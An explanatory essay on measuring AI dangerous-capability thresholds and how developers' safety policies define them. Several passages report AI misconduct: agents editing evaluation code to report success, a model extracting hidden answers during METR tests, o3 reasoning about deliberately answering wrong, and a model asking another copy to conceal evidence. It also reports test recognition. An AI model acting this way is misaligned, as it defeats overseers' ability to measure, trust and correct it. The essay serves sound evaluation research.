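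Their view seems more useful for a threshold. If ten dollars' worth of training turns a model from useless at virology into an expert, it is hard to believe that the training taught it the subject. And if someone has stolen the model, it makes little difference whether we say the model already had the capability or gained it through training, because the thief can pay for the same training.

### Why a measured capability is a lower bound

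Elicitation is testers' effort to bring out a model's best performance. They might rewrite prompts, repair broken tools, let the model use more computing power or train it further.

The conditional definition explains why this is necessary. Write s(B) for the model's success rate under conditions B, counting only real attempts. Whether the model has the capability depends on the highest value of s(B) across all permitted conditions. But testers can try only some of those conditions, and

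highest s(B) among the conditions tried ≤ highest s(B) among all permitted conditions

Apart from sampling error, a measured capability is a lower bound on the real one. A model that succeeds reliably under one set of conditions has the capability, but a model that fails might still succeed under conditions that nobody tried.

*The Master Key Hypothesis* instead uses a rule based on average performance over a range of prompts. Under this rule, a model that refuses ninety-nine prompts out of a hundred and gives complete instructions in reply to the last would score very low. An attacker would look for the prompt that works, so a threshold for dangerous capabilities should use the model's best result.

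In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) collected evidence of how far scores can understate a model's capability. They read hundreds of logs, which record what an agent did during a test, and drew on reports from other testers. In some tests, errors in using tools accounted for more than half of the failed tasks. Adding missing tools frequently improved performance by over 10%. A bug in scoring one suite of tasks led to a 16% underestimate of Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance.

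They also examined τ-Bench Airline, which tests how agents deal with simulated airline customers. Errors and ambiguities in the tasks had lowered the agents' scores by nearly 50% on a strict measure that credits a task only if the agent succeeds on all five attempts. The choice of measure also makes a large difference. An agent that succeeds on 80% of independent attempts has a 33% chance of succeeding all five times and a more than 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once in five.

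A model's score can also depend on its computing budget. Kirgis and colleagues report that in the network attacks that Folkerts and colleagues studied, performance rose roughly with the logarithm of the amount of text the agents could process, so each tenfold increase in that amount produced about the same improvement. When performance follows this pattern, a score applies only to the budget at which it was measured.

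Scores can also be too high. Kirgis and colleagues list agents that found blog posts with the answers to hacking exercises, and others that changed the evaluation code to report success. A score is a lower bound on a model's capability only after testers have removed these successes.

### One model, two pieces of test software

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small two-dimensional games without instructions. The model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. Software called a harness passes each screen to the model and the model's moves back to the game.

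OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the company investigated a score of only 7.8% by GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra. OpenAI found that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public set of games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

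OpenAI was testing its own model and had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize itself later ran Astra both ways. Its Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. Its Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, these features preserved its private reasoning and compressed long conversations.

With the Standard harness, Astra's score rose from 17.5% at low reasoning effort to 62.7% at the maximum, although it scored 35.2% with reasoning switched off. With the adapter, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting. So even the measured benefit of extra reasoning depends on the harness.

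The better result also cost less, at $18,817 compared with $26,098. Both figures exceed the $10,000-per-run limit in ARC Prize's testing policy, so publishing a test condition evidently doesn't guarantee that testers will follow it.

ARC Prize has two harnesses. It says the Standard one compares models under the same minimal conditions, while the adapter measures what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. The two measurements are easy to confuse. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that many news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the scores came from different harnesses.

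François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, considers it unfair to use harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He accepts general settings available to all of a developer's customers if the settings and costs are clearly reported. Harding and Sharadin would say that identical conditions can also be unfair, because they may hold one model back more than another.

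The 99.9% figure is the better guide for a capability threshold. The settings behind it are close to what a user would have, since OpenAI uses the same kinds of settings in its own products.

### A time horizon with three values

A time horizon measures a model's ability in hours of human work. METR's researchers proposed it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then ran AI models on the same tasks. Models tend to succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. A standard way to describe the decline is the curve

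p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p(t) is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person t hours, and β sets how steeply the chance falls as t increases. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. As eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out, the time horizon is not how long the model can keep running. The model might take ten minutes to finish a task that takes a person eleven hours.

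Multiplying the time a task takes people by a given factor doesn't always make it harder for AI models by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Tasks that take people thirty minutes were barely harder for the models than tasks that take two minutes. Raising a model's time horizon from three minutes to thirty was therefore much easier than raising it from thirty minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

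METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol in June and ran into a different problem. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it submitted intermediate work containing code that exposed the hidden tests. METR calculated the horizon in three ways, which would have the following results for a rule with a line at 24 hours:

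| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Verdict at 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Below |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Above |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range | Above |

METR's standard method is to count cheating as failure. But copying the answer doesn't show that a model couldn't have done the work. Excluding those attempts is closest to Harding and Sharadin's procedure, since the model wasn't attempting the task in the intended sense. But this left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which is the weakness Harding and Sharadin warned about. Counting the attempts as successes is hard to defend if the threshold concerns software development, though they might be good evidence if it concerns hacking.

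Agreeing on a scoring rule wouldn't have settled the matter, because the intervals for the first two estimates both include 24 hours and METR doesn't regard any of the three as a robust measurement. METR concluded that Sol had not reached OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, but this was an expert judgement based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, rather than on these estimates.

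The human times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, estimates that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, enough to raise 11.3 hours to 26. The estimate is one pseudonymous author's work.

The choice of tasks also matters. In November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). For example, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. A long time horizon on tasks with checkable answers may therefore be weak evidence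 of how well a model does work that depends on judgement.

### Underperformance and test recognition

The results discussed so far depend on conditions that a tester can list and control, but this no longer holds if the model's behaviour depends on what it infers about the test.

A model may deliberately underperform, or sandbag, giving worse answers than it could because it reasons that a good result would have bad consequences. Kirgis and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment on OpenAI's o3. In its written reasoning, the model inferred that it would be penalised for doing too well on physics questions and concluded that "we should intentionally answer incorrectly". In another instance, it considered underperforming but answered honestly.

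Testers have begun to check whether models strategically underperform on evaluations. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes using an AI system to review GPT-5's reasoning. The review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be strategically underperforming, although it also found many cases of cheating.

Under an operational definition, a model that sandbags, or deliberately underperforms on a test, would lack the capability. The conditional definition handles this case better. The model's wrong answers weren't real attempts, so testers should discard them, and the model may still have the capability.

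Harding and Sharadin's behavioural test can miss a capability when a model doesn't report the answer it computes. Suppose a model adds correctly but then reports a number that is one too high. It answers 58 to "23 + 34", 59 when 24 replaces 23, and 58 again when only the wording changes. It passes the test for trying to add, so its wrong answers look like failed attempts. A tester would soon notice the pattern, and "adds correctly, then adds one" would explain it better than an inability to add. If the errors were less regular, testers might have to examine the model's internal computation, which Harding and Sharadin accept will sometimes be necessary.

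A model may also recognise that it is being tested. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in Sol, along with reasoning about the evaluation environment. Recognising a test doesn't by itself lower a model's score, but it means the score can depend partly on the model's being in a test. Testers can make a test look more like ordinary use, but they can't run another test to compare the model's behaviour in and out of tests.

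A model's ability to recognise tests affects some indicators more than others. A model can't write a working exploit merely because it has recognised a test, so a high score on a secure hacking task remains good evidence of ability. A low score is weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability. Refusal rates, such as the one in xAI's release condition, are especially vulnerable, because a model could refuse in tests and comply elsewhere.

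METR takes some comfort from how openly Sol misbehaved. OpenAI had not trained the model to make its written reasoning look better, and it had caught incidents through its monitoring, including attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence. So METR thinks more dangerous tendencies would probably have shown up as well. It would worry more about a later model that misbehaved far less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. METR says nobody can settle this with a traditional test before release, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

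### What a threshold clause should fix

A clause can't remove these problems, but it can stop people from arguing about the test conditions after they have seen the result. Take the imaginary ban on models that can do a week of AI research, with its fifty test projects. A more complete version might specify:

1. Tools: a code interpreter, internet access and any publicly available agent software, with the developer's content filters switched off.
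2. Budget: up to $10,000 of computing for each attempt.
3. Attempts: up to ten for each project, after which the model has to choose one result to submit.
4. Success rate: at least half of the projects, with attempts that exploit faults in the test left out, and a minimum number of valid attempts.
5. Permitted modification: further training that uses up to 1% of the computing that went into the original model.

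The numbers are invented, but each item would settle a dispute that has come up with real models. The item about filters, for example, matters because a model behind a perfect filter still has its capability, as Harding and Sharadin point out, even though the product as a whole does not. A thief would get the model without the filter. The model must choose its own submission because a tester with an answer key could pick the one good result out of ten, while a real user might not be able to tell which one was good.

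The limits on tools, budget and training should be ceilings, so that a developer can't escape the ban by using a slightly different tool. A model crosses the threshold if any combination within these limits produces the required success rate. Testers therefore have to search for the best combination, and not finding one that reaches the required rate doesn't prove that none exists.

The ceilings also have to suit the threat. If they are too low, the clause won't cover what a determined attacker could do. If they allow almost as much training as it takes to build a new model, almost any model will count as dangerous. A small criminal group using a model through its public interface can't retrain it, while a state that has stolen the model can spend millions of dollars doing so. A rule meant to cover both would need two sets of conditions, and the same model could be below the threshold for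 the group and above it for the state.

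## Thresholds described in words

Few companies specify their test conditions in nearly this much detail. Most describe the dangerous capability in ordinary language and decide which evidence counts once they have a model to evaluate.

### Why Anthropic stopped naming its tests

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, specified evaluations in advance, including some placeholder tasks for measuring how well a model works on its own. It also fixed some test conditions, such as using 1% of compute for elicitation.

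A year later, the company reviewed how well it had followed these rules, and its page of policy updates lists where it fell short (Anthropic, 2026). Its staff had replaced the placeholder tasks with ones they thought were better, although on one reading the policy required an amendment first. They had also finished a round of evaluations three days late, using the extra time to improve their elicitation.

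The second version, in October 2024, dropped the named tests and instead required Anthropic to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic made the change because tests chosen in advance may miss new risks or raise concern about models well below the level that matters. The best tests also changed so often that it was impractical for the board to approve them beforehand.

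The best argument for thresholds described in words is that they remain usable when any one test fails. If the answers to a benchmark leak into a model's training data, testers can replace the benchmark, and the threshold still covers the same capability. People can also use evidence that no test designer planned for, such as interviews with staff who work with the model every day.

The drawback is that somebody has to make the judgement, and in a voluntary policy that is usually the company being judged. At Anthropic, the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. They also decide what happens to the model.

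In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic says it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. It also acknowledges that companies may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. In an earlier policy, Anthropic committed to defining the evaluations for the next level of danger by the time it built models at the current level. It dropped that commitment in March 2025 as an unnecessary complication.

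### The changing threshold for AI research

Anthropic has rewritten its threshold for automated AI research several times. These are the main versions:

| Version | What would count as reaching the threshold |
|---|---|
| 2.1, March 2025 | Lower level: a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Upper level: effective compute grows about 1,000 times in a year, against a usual 35 |
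| 3.0, February 2026 | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
| 3.1, April 2026 | The same idea, with progress defined as progress in overall AI capabilities |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Models could replace the whole research staff, or progress doubles for reasons that probably include automation |

Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the algorithms. If a new algorithm gets the same result from half the computing power, a given amount of computing power provides twice the effective compute. The figure of 1,000 is roughly two ordinary years' growth in a single year, since 35-fold annual growth compounds to 1,225-fold over two years.

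The lower level in version 2.1 has been hard to apply, even though Anthropic employs researchers and knows what they do. When the company announced on 10 February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this level, it acknowledged that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that doing so took assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model without waiting for the model to cross the threshold.

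Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the lower threshold. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, points out that this also removed a commitment. Under the old policy, if a model could do an entry-level researcher's work, Anthropic would have had to explain how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The new policy only recommends that the industry make a "strong argument" of this kind, and only at the higher threshold.

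Anthropic removed the threshold in version 3.0, a rewrite of the whole policy. The timing looks bad because its models were getting close to the threshold, but Anthropic had broader reasons for the rewrite. The old policy implied that the company would pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptable. Anthropic now argued that pausing alone could make the world less safe, because developers with weaker protections would set the pace. It dropped the implied promise to pause and separated what it would do regardless of competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do.

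Williams and Freund report another reason, which applies to any threshold a company judges for itself. Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, because doing so would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause. Version 3.0 made these consequences lighter and added Risk Reports, published every three to six months, in which the company explains how dangerous it thinks its models are. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably, because they prefer honest plans to promises nobody would keep. They still object that Anthropic will largely be assessing itself.

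Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) reworded the threshold to describe a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers noticed that this could mean either doubling the rate of progress or doubling researchers' productivity. Version 3.1 specified that it meant the rate of progress.

Under version 3.4, the company has not crossed the threshold if AI progress is steady or slowing, even if it would be far slower without AI tools. The threshold is meant to catch progress that is becoming self-reinforcing, and a steady trend may simply continue. Anthropic adds that this idea "has proven difficult to operationalize".

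### How 9 becomes 81

Version 3.4 gives two ways to reach the threshold. The first is for Anthropic's models to be able to replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress, which has three parts:

1. Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the baseline rate.
2. It is plausible that the automation of research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.
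3. If the trend continues, it seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

The policy explains the doubling with an example. In a normal year, training compute grows by a factor of 3 and algorithms become 3 times as efficient, so effective compute grows by a factor of 9. Twice the rate of progress means two normal years of growth in one year, so effective compute grows by a factor of 81 (9 × 9) rather than 18.

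More generally, if effective compute normally grows by a factor b in a year and has now grown by a factor G, progress is going at

k = ln G / ln b

times its usual rate. The threshold is k = 2, which is the same as G = b².

A small change in the baseline can change whether a company is over the threshold. Suppose effective compute grew by a factor of 60 last year. If the normal factor is 9, k is 1.86 and the company is below the threshold, but if it is 7, k is 2.10 and the company is over it.

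Version 3.0 at least used a fixed historical period as its baseline. In version 3.4, progress has to be twice as fast as each of two baselines. One is the fastest rate Anthropic has seen, without much help from AI, over at least three generations of models. The other is the rate it would expect now without such help. Nobody can observe the second rate, because Anthropic's researchers do use AI, so somebody has to estimate it.

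It is just as hard to avoid judging the cause. A company could reach 81 without automating anything, by buying enough chips to grow its compute 27 times while its algorithms become the usual 3 times as efficient. That would double the rate of progress. If compute instead grows by the usual 3 times, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, that is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one. Even then, the cause might be a hiring spree or a lucky discovery rather than automation.

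Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much AI would have to help the researchers. She uses a simple model in which researchers' labour and the computing they use for experiments are about equally important:

speed of algorithmic progress = √(labour × experimental compute)

Cotra allows for algorithms improving two to three times as fast, which takes four to nine times the labour without extra computing. She thinks the labour needed is now nearer ten times, because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas faster.

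The same model shows why the ambiguity in version 3.0 mattered. If AI only doubled researchers' productivity, algorithms would improve about 1.4 (√2) times as fast. With compute growing as usual, overall progress would be about 1.2 times its normal rate. So one reading of the sentence would have put the threshold at about 1.2 times the normal rate of progress, and the other at 2 times.

### Applying the clause in 2026

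In February 2026, Anthropic published a Risk Report arguing that its models up to Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of a catastrophe through automated research. METR examined the argument with access to some unpublished material, and its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report didn't adequately support this claim. An outsider could at least assess the argument because Anthropic had put it in writing.

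In the next Risk Report, which came out in August and covered models as of 15 July, Anthropic judged that its research was speeding up "by less than a factor of 2". In September it released Claude Opus 5.5. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the system card, the safety document that accompanies a model. That estimate doesn't rule out a factor of 2, so it couldn't by itself show whether the threshold had been crossed. By early November, Anthropic had still not declared any of its current models over the threshold.

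METR spent eleven weeks looking at Anthropic's internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from figures in the unpublished version of the August report. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed in July.

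METR's second report covered progress up to October. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives its main estimate, which is that Anthropic's models had been improving since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate, measured on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 included the threshold.

The figure also depends on which models are included. Anterola and colleagues calculated 2.7 on the same index from two models released about four months apart, while METR's estimate covered a full year and included models that Anthropic hadn't released. Both calculations assume that a point on the index represents the same amount of progress at every level, which is doubtful for the same reason that time horizons are hard to compare.

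METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't responsible for the acceleration. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that more staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it, but METR didn't think they could explain why it lasted. METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. In informal polls and interviews, staff using the most capable internal model also told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. That is close to the tenfold increase Cotra's model requires, though people aren't necessarily good judges of their own productivity.

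Readers can't check most of this reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers go faster.

Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the unredacted report. She read the public version alongside the policy and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

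Anthropic gave its own assessment in the documents for its stock market flotation. On 2 November, it told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. According to Zinner, it reported on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, had put that model below the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

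These two statements are compatible, because the clause applies if Anthropic "observes or expects" a doubling. Including expectations is useful because a benchmark score can reveal faster progress only after somebody has done the research and trained the model, so a rule that relies on scores alone will always apply late. In its filing of 2 November, Anthropic admitted that it had once noticed a significant acceleration only after it had happened.

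An expectation is much harder for an outsider to check than a test result. The filing doesn't specify which future models Anthropic had in mind or how much acceleration it expected from them. METR had seen forecasts for future models, but Anthropic wouldn't let it describe them.

If Anthropic's account of incentives is right, lighter consequences should make a company more willing to declare that it has crossed a threshold. Version 3.4 attaches some consequences to a crossing. Anthropic plans to log all its critical AI development work, use AI to search the logs for security threats, and fund ambitious security research. It must also get an outside review of any Risk Report that covers models over the threshold and has significant redactions. None of these measures automatically stops development. The November declaration fits the prediction, but it is only one case, and a company selling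 shares has legal reasons to be frank with investors regardless of its safety policy.

Anthropic later adopted a waiting period that the policy doesn't require. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that from 30 November the company committed to waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommended 60 to 90 days in the same announcement. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that Anthropic is also considering revising the policy again to preserve human control over the development of its models.

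### OpenAI's two indicators

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, last published in full in April 2025, has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024.

The "Critical" level is for models that can improve themselves by fully automating AI research. OpenAI gives two indicators, and either is enough. The leading indicator is an AI agent that works as a superhuman research scientist. The lagging indicator is a generational improvement, such as the one between its models o1 and o3, in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, at a pace the company can sustain for several months.

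The leading indicator could give a warning before progress accelerates, but OpenAI would have to decide what makes a research scientist superhuman. The lagging indicator is closer to a measurement, although people could still disagree about what counts as a generation. It would also come late. If "several months" means three, a company would have made fifteen months of ordinary progress before the indicator confirmed a problem.

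OpenAI's lagging indicator is also much more demanding than Anthropic's doubling. A laboratory that sustained twice its previous speed could cross Anthropic's threshold and still be far below OpenAI's. Both companies describe roughly the same danger, so a regulator who told each laboratory to follow its own policy would apply two different rules to it.

OpenAI is changing its framework, as Constantin (2026) reported on 18 August in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Two weeks later, the company still used the existing framework to designate GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, as OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains. By the end of November, it did not appear to have published the new version.

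OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) does, however, describe some of the company's new practice. The company says a model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before it goes to the public. At each stage, staff evaluate whether the combined protections are sufficient for what the model can do and what it has access to. Somebody again has to interpret "sufficient", and the reviewers are an internal advisory group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

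OpenAI has also called for capability thresholds shared by all the leading developers, who would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each one. According to *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, an article in the Ukrainian outlet РБК-Україна, the company suggests perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, as the nearest thing to an IQ score for AI, to be combined with other tests. This would add a numerical measure to thresholds described in words, although OpenAI accepts that a measure of intelligence doesn't show whether people can control the model.

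### Google DeepMind's alert tests

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Its September 2025 framework includes one for "substantially accelerating" AI progress and another for a model that could fully automate the work of any Google team trying to improve AI, at roughly comparable cost.

DeepMind describes its critical levels in words, but it also runs early warning evaluations with alert thresholds, which a model should reach some time before the critical level. When a model reaches an alert threshold, staff examine it more closely and prepare the safeguards. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for helping with cyberattacks. DeepMind judged that it had not reached the critical level, but thought a later version might do so within months.

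An alert test can be crude without doing much harm, because a false alarm only leads to more testing. Alerts also make it a little easier for outsiders to hold a company accountable than a purely verbal threshold does, since a company that has announced an alert will find it hard to claim later that it had no warning. But DeepMind still judges for itself whether the model has reached the level described in words, and no alert will go off for any part of that description it has no test for.

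### The December 2025 rating

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues published a rating of how well companies identify, analyse and reduce risks and assign responsibility for them. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%.

One of their complaints is that companies don't map their thresholds to the tests they run. A reader may find a threshold in a company's framework and test results in its system card, but no explanation of which results would have meant the model had crossed the threshold.

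The grades assess companies' documents rather than their behaviour. A company could get a high score for a detailed framework that it then ignores, or a low score despite careful work that it never wrote down. The criteria also come from industries with much longer experience of their own failures. An aircraft manufacturer can state an acceptable failure rate because it has records of many flights, while nobody has comparable records of AI models helping people to build weapons.

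The companies answer this kind of criticism in their policies. Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds as flexible. Anthropic argues that tests named in advance go out of date, and its experience with its placeholder tasks supports that argument.

A company can keep the freedom to change its tests and still publish, after each evaluation, which results it counted for and against a threshold and what result would have changed its conclusion. Anthropic's policy already requires some of this, since its Risk Reports must include the evidence about each model's capabilities and discuss whether the company has crossed its thresholds. But when Anthropic declared in November that the AI research threshold had been met, it didn't publish the forecasts behind the decision.

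## Ruling a capability in or out

When Anthropic declared in November that it had met its AI research threshold, people could ask whether it had enough evidence. Declaring a model to be below a threshold is harder to defend, because a single genuine success shows that a model can do a task, while a failure shows only that it didn't do it on that occasion, with those tools and that prompt.

### What sixty failures show

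Suppose testers give a model the same dangerous task 60 times and it fails every time. If the attempts are independent and p is the true chance of success on each one, the chance of 60 failures in a row is (1 − p)^60. To put a limit on p, statisticians ask how high it could be before such a run of failures became a one-in-twenty event:

(1 − p)^60 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

If a model fails all 60 trials of a task, testers can say with 95% confidence that it succeeds less than about 5% of the time. When a model fails every trial in a test of a different size, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives the approximate upper limit on its success rate.

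A success rate below 5% can still be dangerous. A model with a true success rate of 1% would fail all 60 trials about 55% of the time (0.99^60 ≈ 0.55), but an attacker who used it for 300 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

The upper limit on the success rate falls slowly as testers add trials. Lowering it to 1% takes 299 trials without a success, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000. These limits apply to a single attempt, but the risk depends on the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once over all attempts. If the attacker tries as many times as the testers did, an unbroken run of failures in testing is compatible with the attacker having up to a 95% chance of success. To get that chance below 5%, the testers need about 58 times as many trials as the attacker will make, or about 17,500 trials for an attacker with 300 attempts. Testers might manage this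 with questions that a model answers in seconds, but not with tasks that take it a day.

A capability is much easier to rule out if the threshold requires the model to succeed reliably. A model that succeeds at least half the time has at most about a 3% chance of failing five times in a row, so five straight failures are good evidence that it isn't that reliable. Ruling out a capability is hard mainly when one success in hundreds of attempts is enough to cause harm.

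But these limits hold only for the conditions tested. Barnett and Thiergart's *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) gives an example from cybersecurity. In one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo could exploit only 5% of the software flaws of a certain type. A later project gave the same model better software to work with, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when it could try several times. Repeating the original test many more times would only have made the 5% estimate more precise.

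### What a finding of absence assumes

Barnett and Thiergart work at MIRI, the nonprofit that argues for limits on training compute. In an earlier paper, *Declare and Justify* (2024), they describe how testers usually rule out dangerous capabilities in a finished model. The testers list the ways the model could cause harm, design safer tasks that stand in for those harms, and try to get the model to do them. If it can't, the testers infer that it probably lacks the dangerous capability. Barnett and Thiergart identify three assumptions behind that inference, and consider each easier to justify when the risk is people misusing the model than when it is the model acting on its own.

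| Assumption | Misuse by people | A model acting on its own |
|---|---|---|
| The testers have considered every relevant way of causing harm | Perhaps justifiable, if they can find whatever attackers could find | Much harder, because the model may notice ways that people miss |
| A model that fails the stand-in task would also fail the dangerous one | Perhaps justifiable, with expert knowledge of the threat | Unclear, because the model may not need the tested skill |
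| The testers have brought out enough of the model's ability | Perhaps justifiable, if they have better access than attackers | Unclear, because they would have to get close to the model's true limit |

The assumption about stand-in tasks is easy to overlook. Suppose testers want to know whether a model could get into a company's network, so they check whether it can write malicious software. It can't, but it is very good at persuading employees to give away their passwords. The testers would be wrong to conclude that the model couldn't get into the network, even though their result about the software was accurate.

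To rule out misuse, testers have to get more out of a model than attackers could, but they don't have to find everything it can do. A developer can help by giving them a version of the model without safety training and letting them train it further. This advantage disappears if the developer publishes the model or somebody steals it. A finding that criminals can't misuse a model may therefore depend on how well the developer protects it from theft. Barnett and Thiergart think testers can probably outdo amateurs but may not match a state, whose abilities are secret.

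Developers face a harder problem when they want to know whether the next model will be safe to train. They usually plan to look for precursors, weaker abilities that should appear before the dangerous one. For instance, a model will probably write simple programs before it writes complicated ones with hidden back doors. Barnett and Thiergart list seven assumptions for this case. Three are versions of the ones in the table, applied to future threats and to precursors. The other four are that the dangerous capability can't appear without the precursors, that the gap between them is wide enough for a test to fall inside it, that testers are tracking everything that improves models, and that their forecasts are accurate. Forecasters normally earn trust through a record of good predictions, but Barnett and Thiergart point out that no such record exists and that few generations of models may remain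 in which to build one.

They recommend that regulators make developers publish these assumptions and justify them to outside experts. If the justification is inadequate, development should stop, as it would if a test revealed an unacceptable danger.

The later paper also claims that failed tests don't provide strong evidence that a capability is absent. That seems too strong for a model far below a threshold. If a model can't write a working twenty-line program, even after further training on the task, nobody needs to worry that it will hack into a well-defended bank. The claim is much more convincing for a model that does part of the dangerous task or only just fails it, and these tend to be the models about which developers most urgently need an answer.

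### How late a crossing comes to light

If tests can miss a capability, a model may be over a threshold for some time before anyone knows. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, offer a mathematical model of the delay. They place all dangers on a single scale. Call the threshold y*, the true level of the best current AI system y_t, and the sensitivity of the available tests at level u of the scale r(u). Once the system has passed the threshold, the chance that no test has yet revealed it is

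P(missed) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y* to y_t

This formula includes only tests at or above the threshold. Tests below it can show that a system is getting close to the threshold, but not that it has crossed it.

In their illustration, the scale runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is at 5, and AI systems climb one level per time step. With fairly weak tests, equivalent to r = 0.5 at every level, testers who notice the crossing notice it 1.5 steps late on average. The chance that the crossing is still unnoticed at level 10 is just under 10%. Tests four times as sensitive shorten the average delay to half a step.

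Now suppose the testers run out of good tests above level 6, so r falls to 0.1. The integral is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.9, and the chance of missing the crossing altogether rises to about 40%. If the threshold is above the level where the good tests run out, the chance is over 80%, and the better tests at lower levels make no difference.

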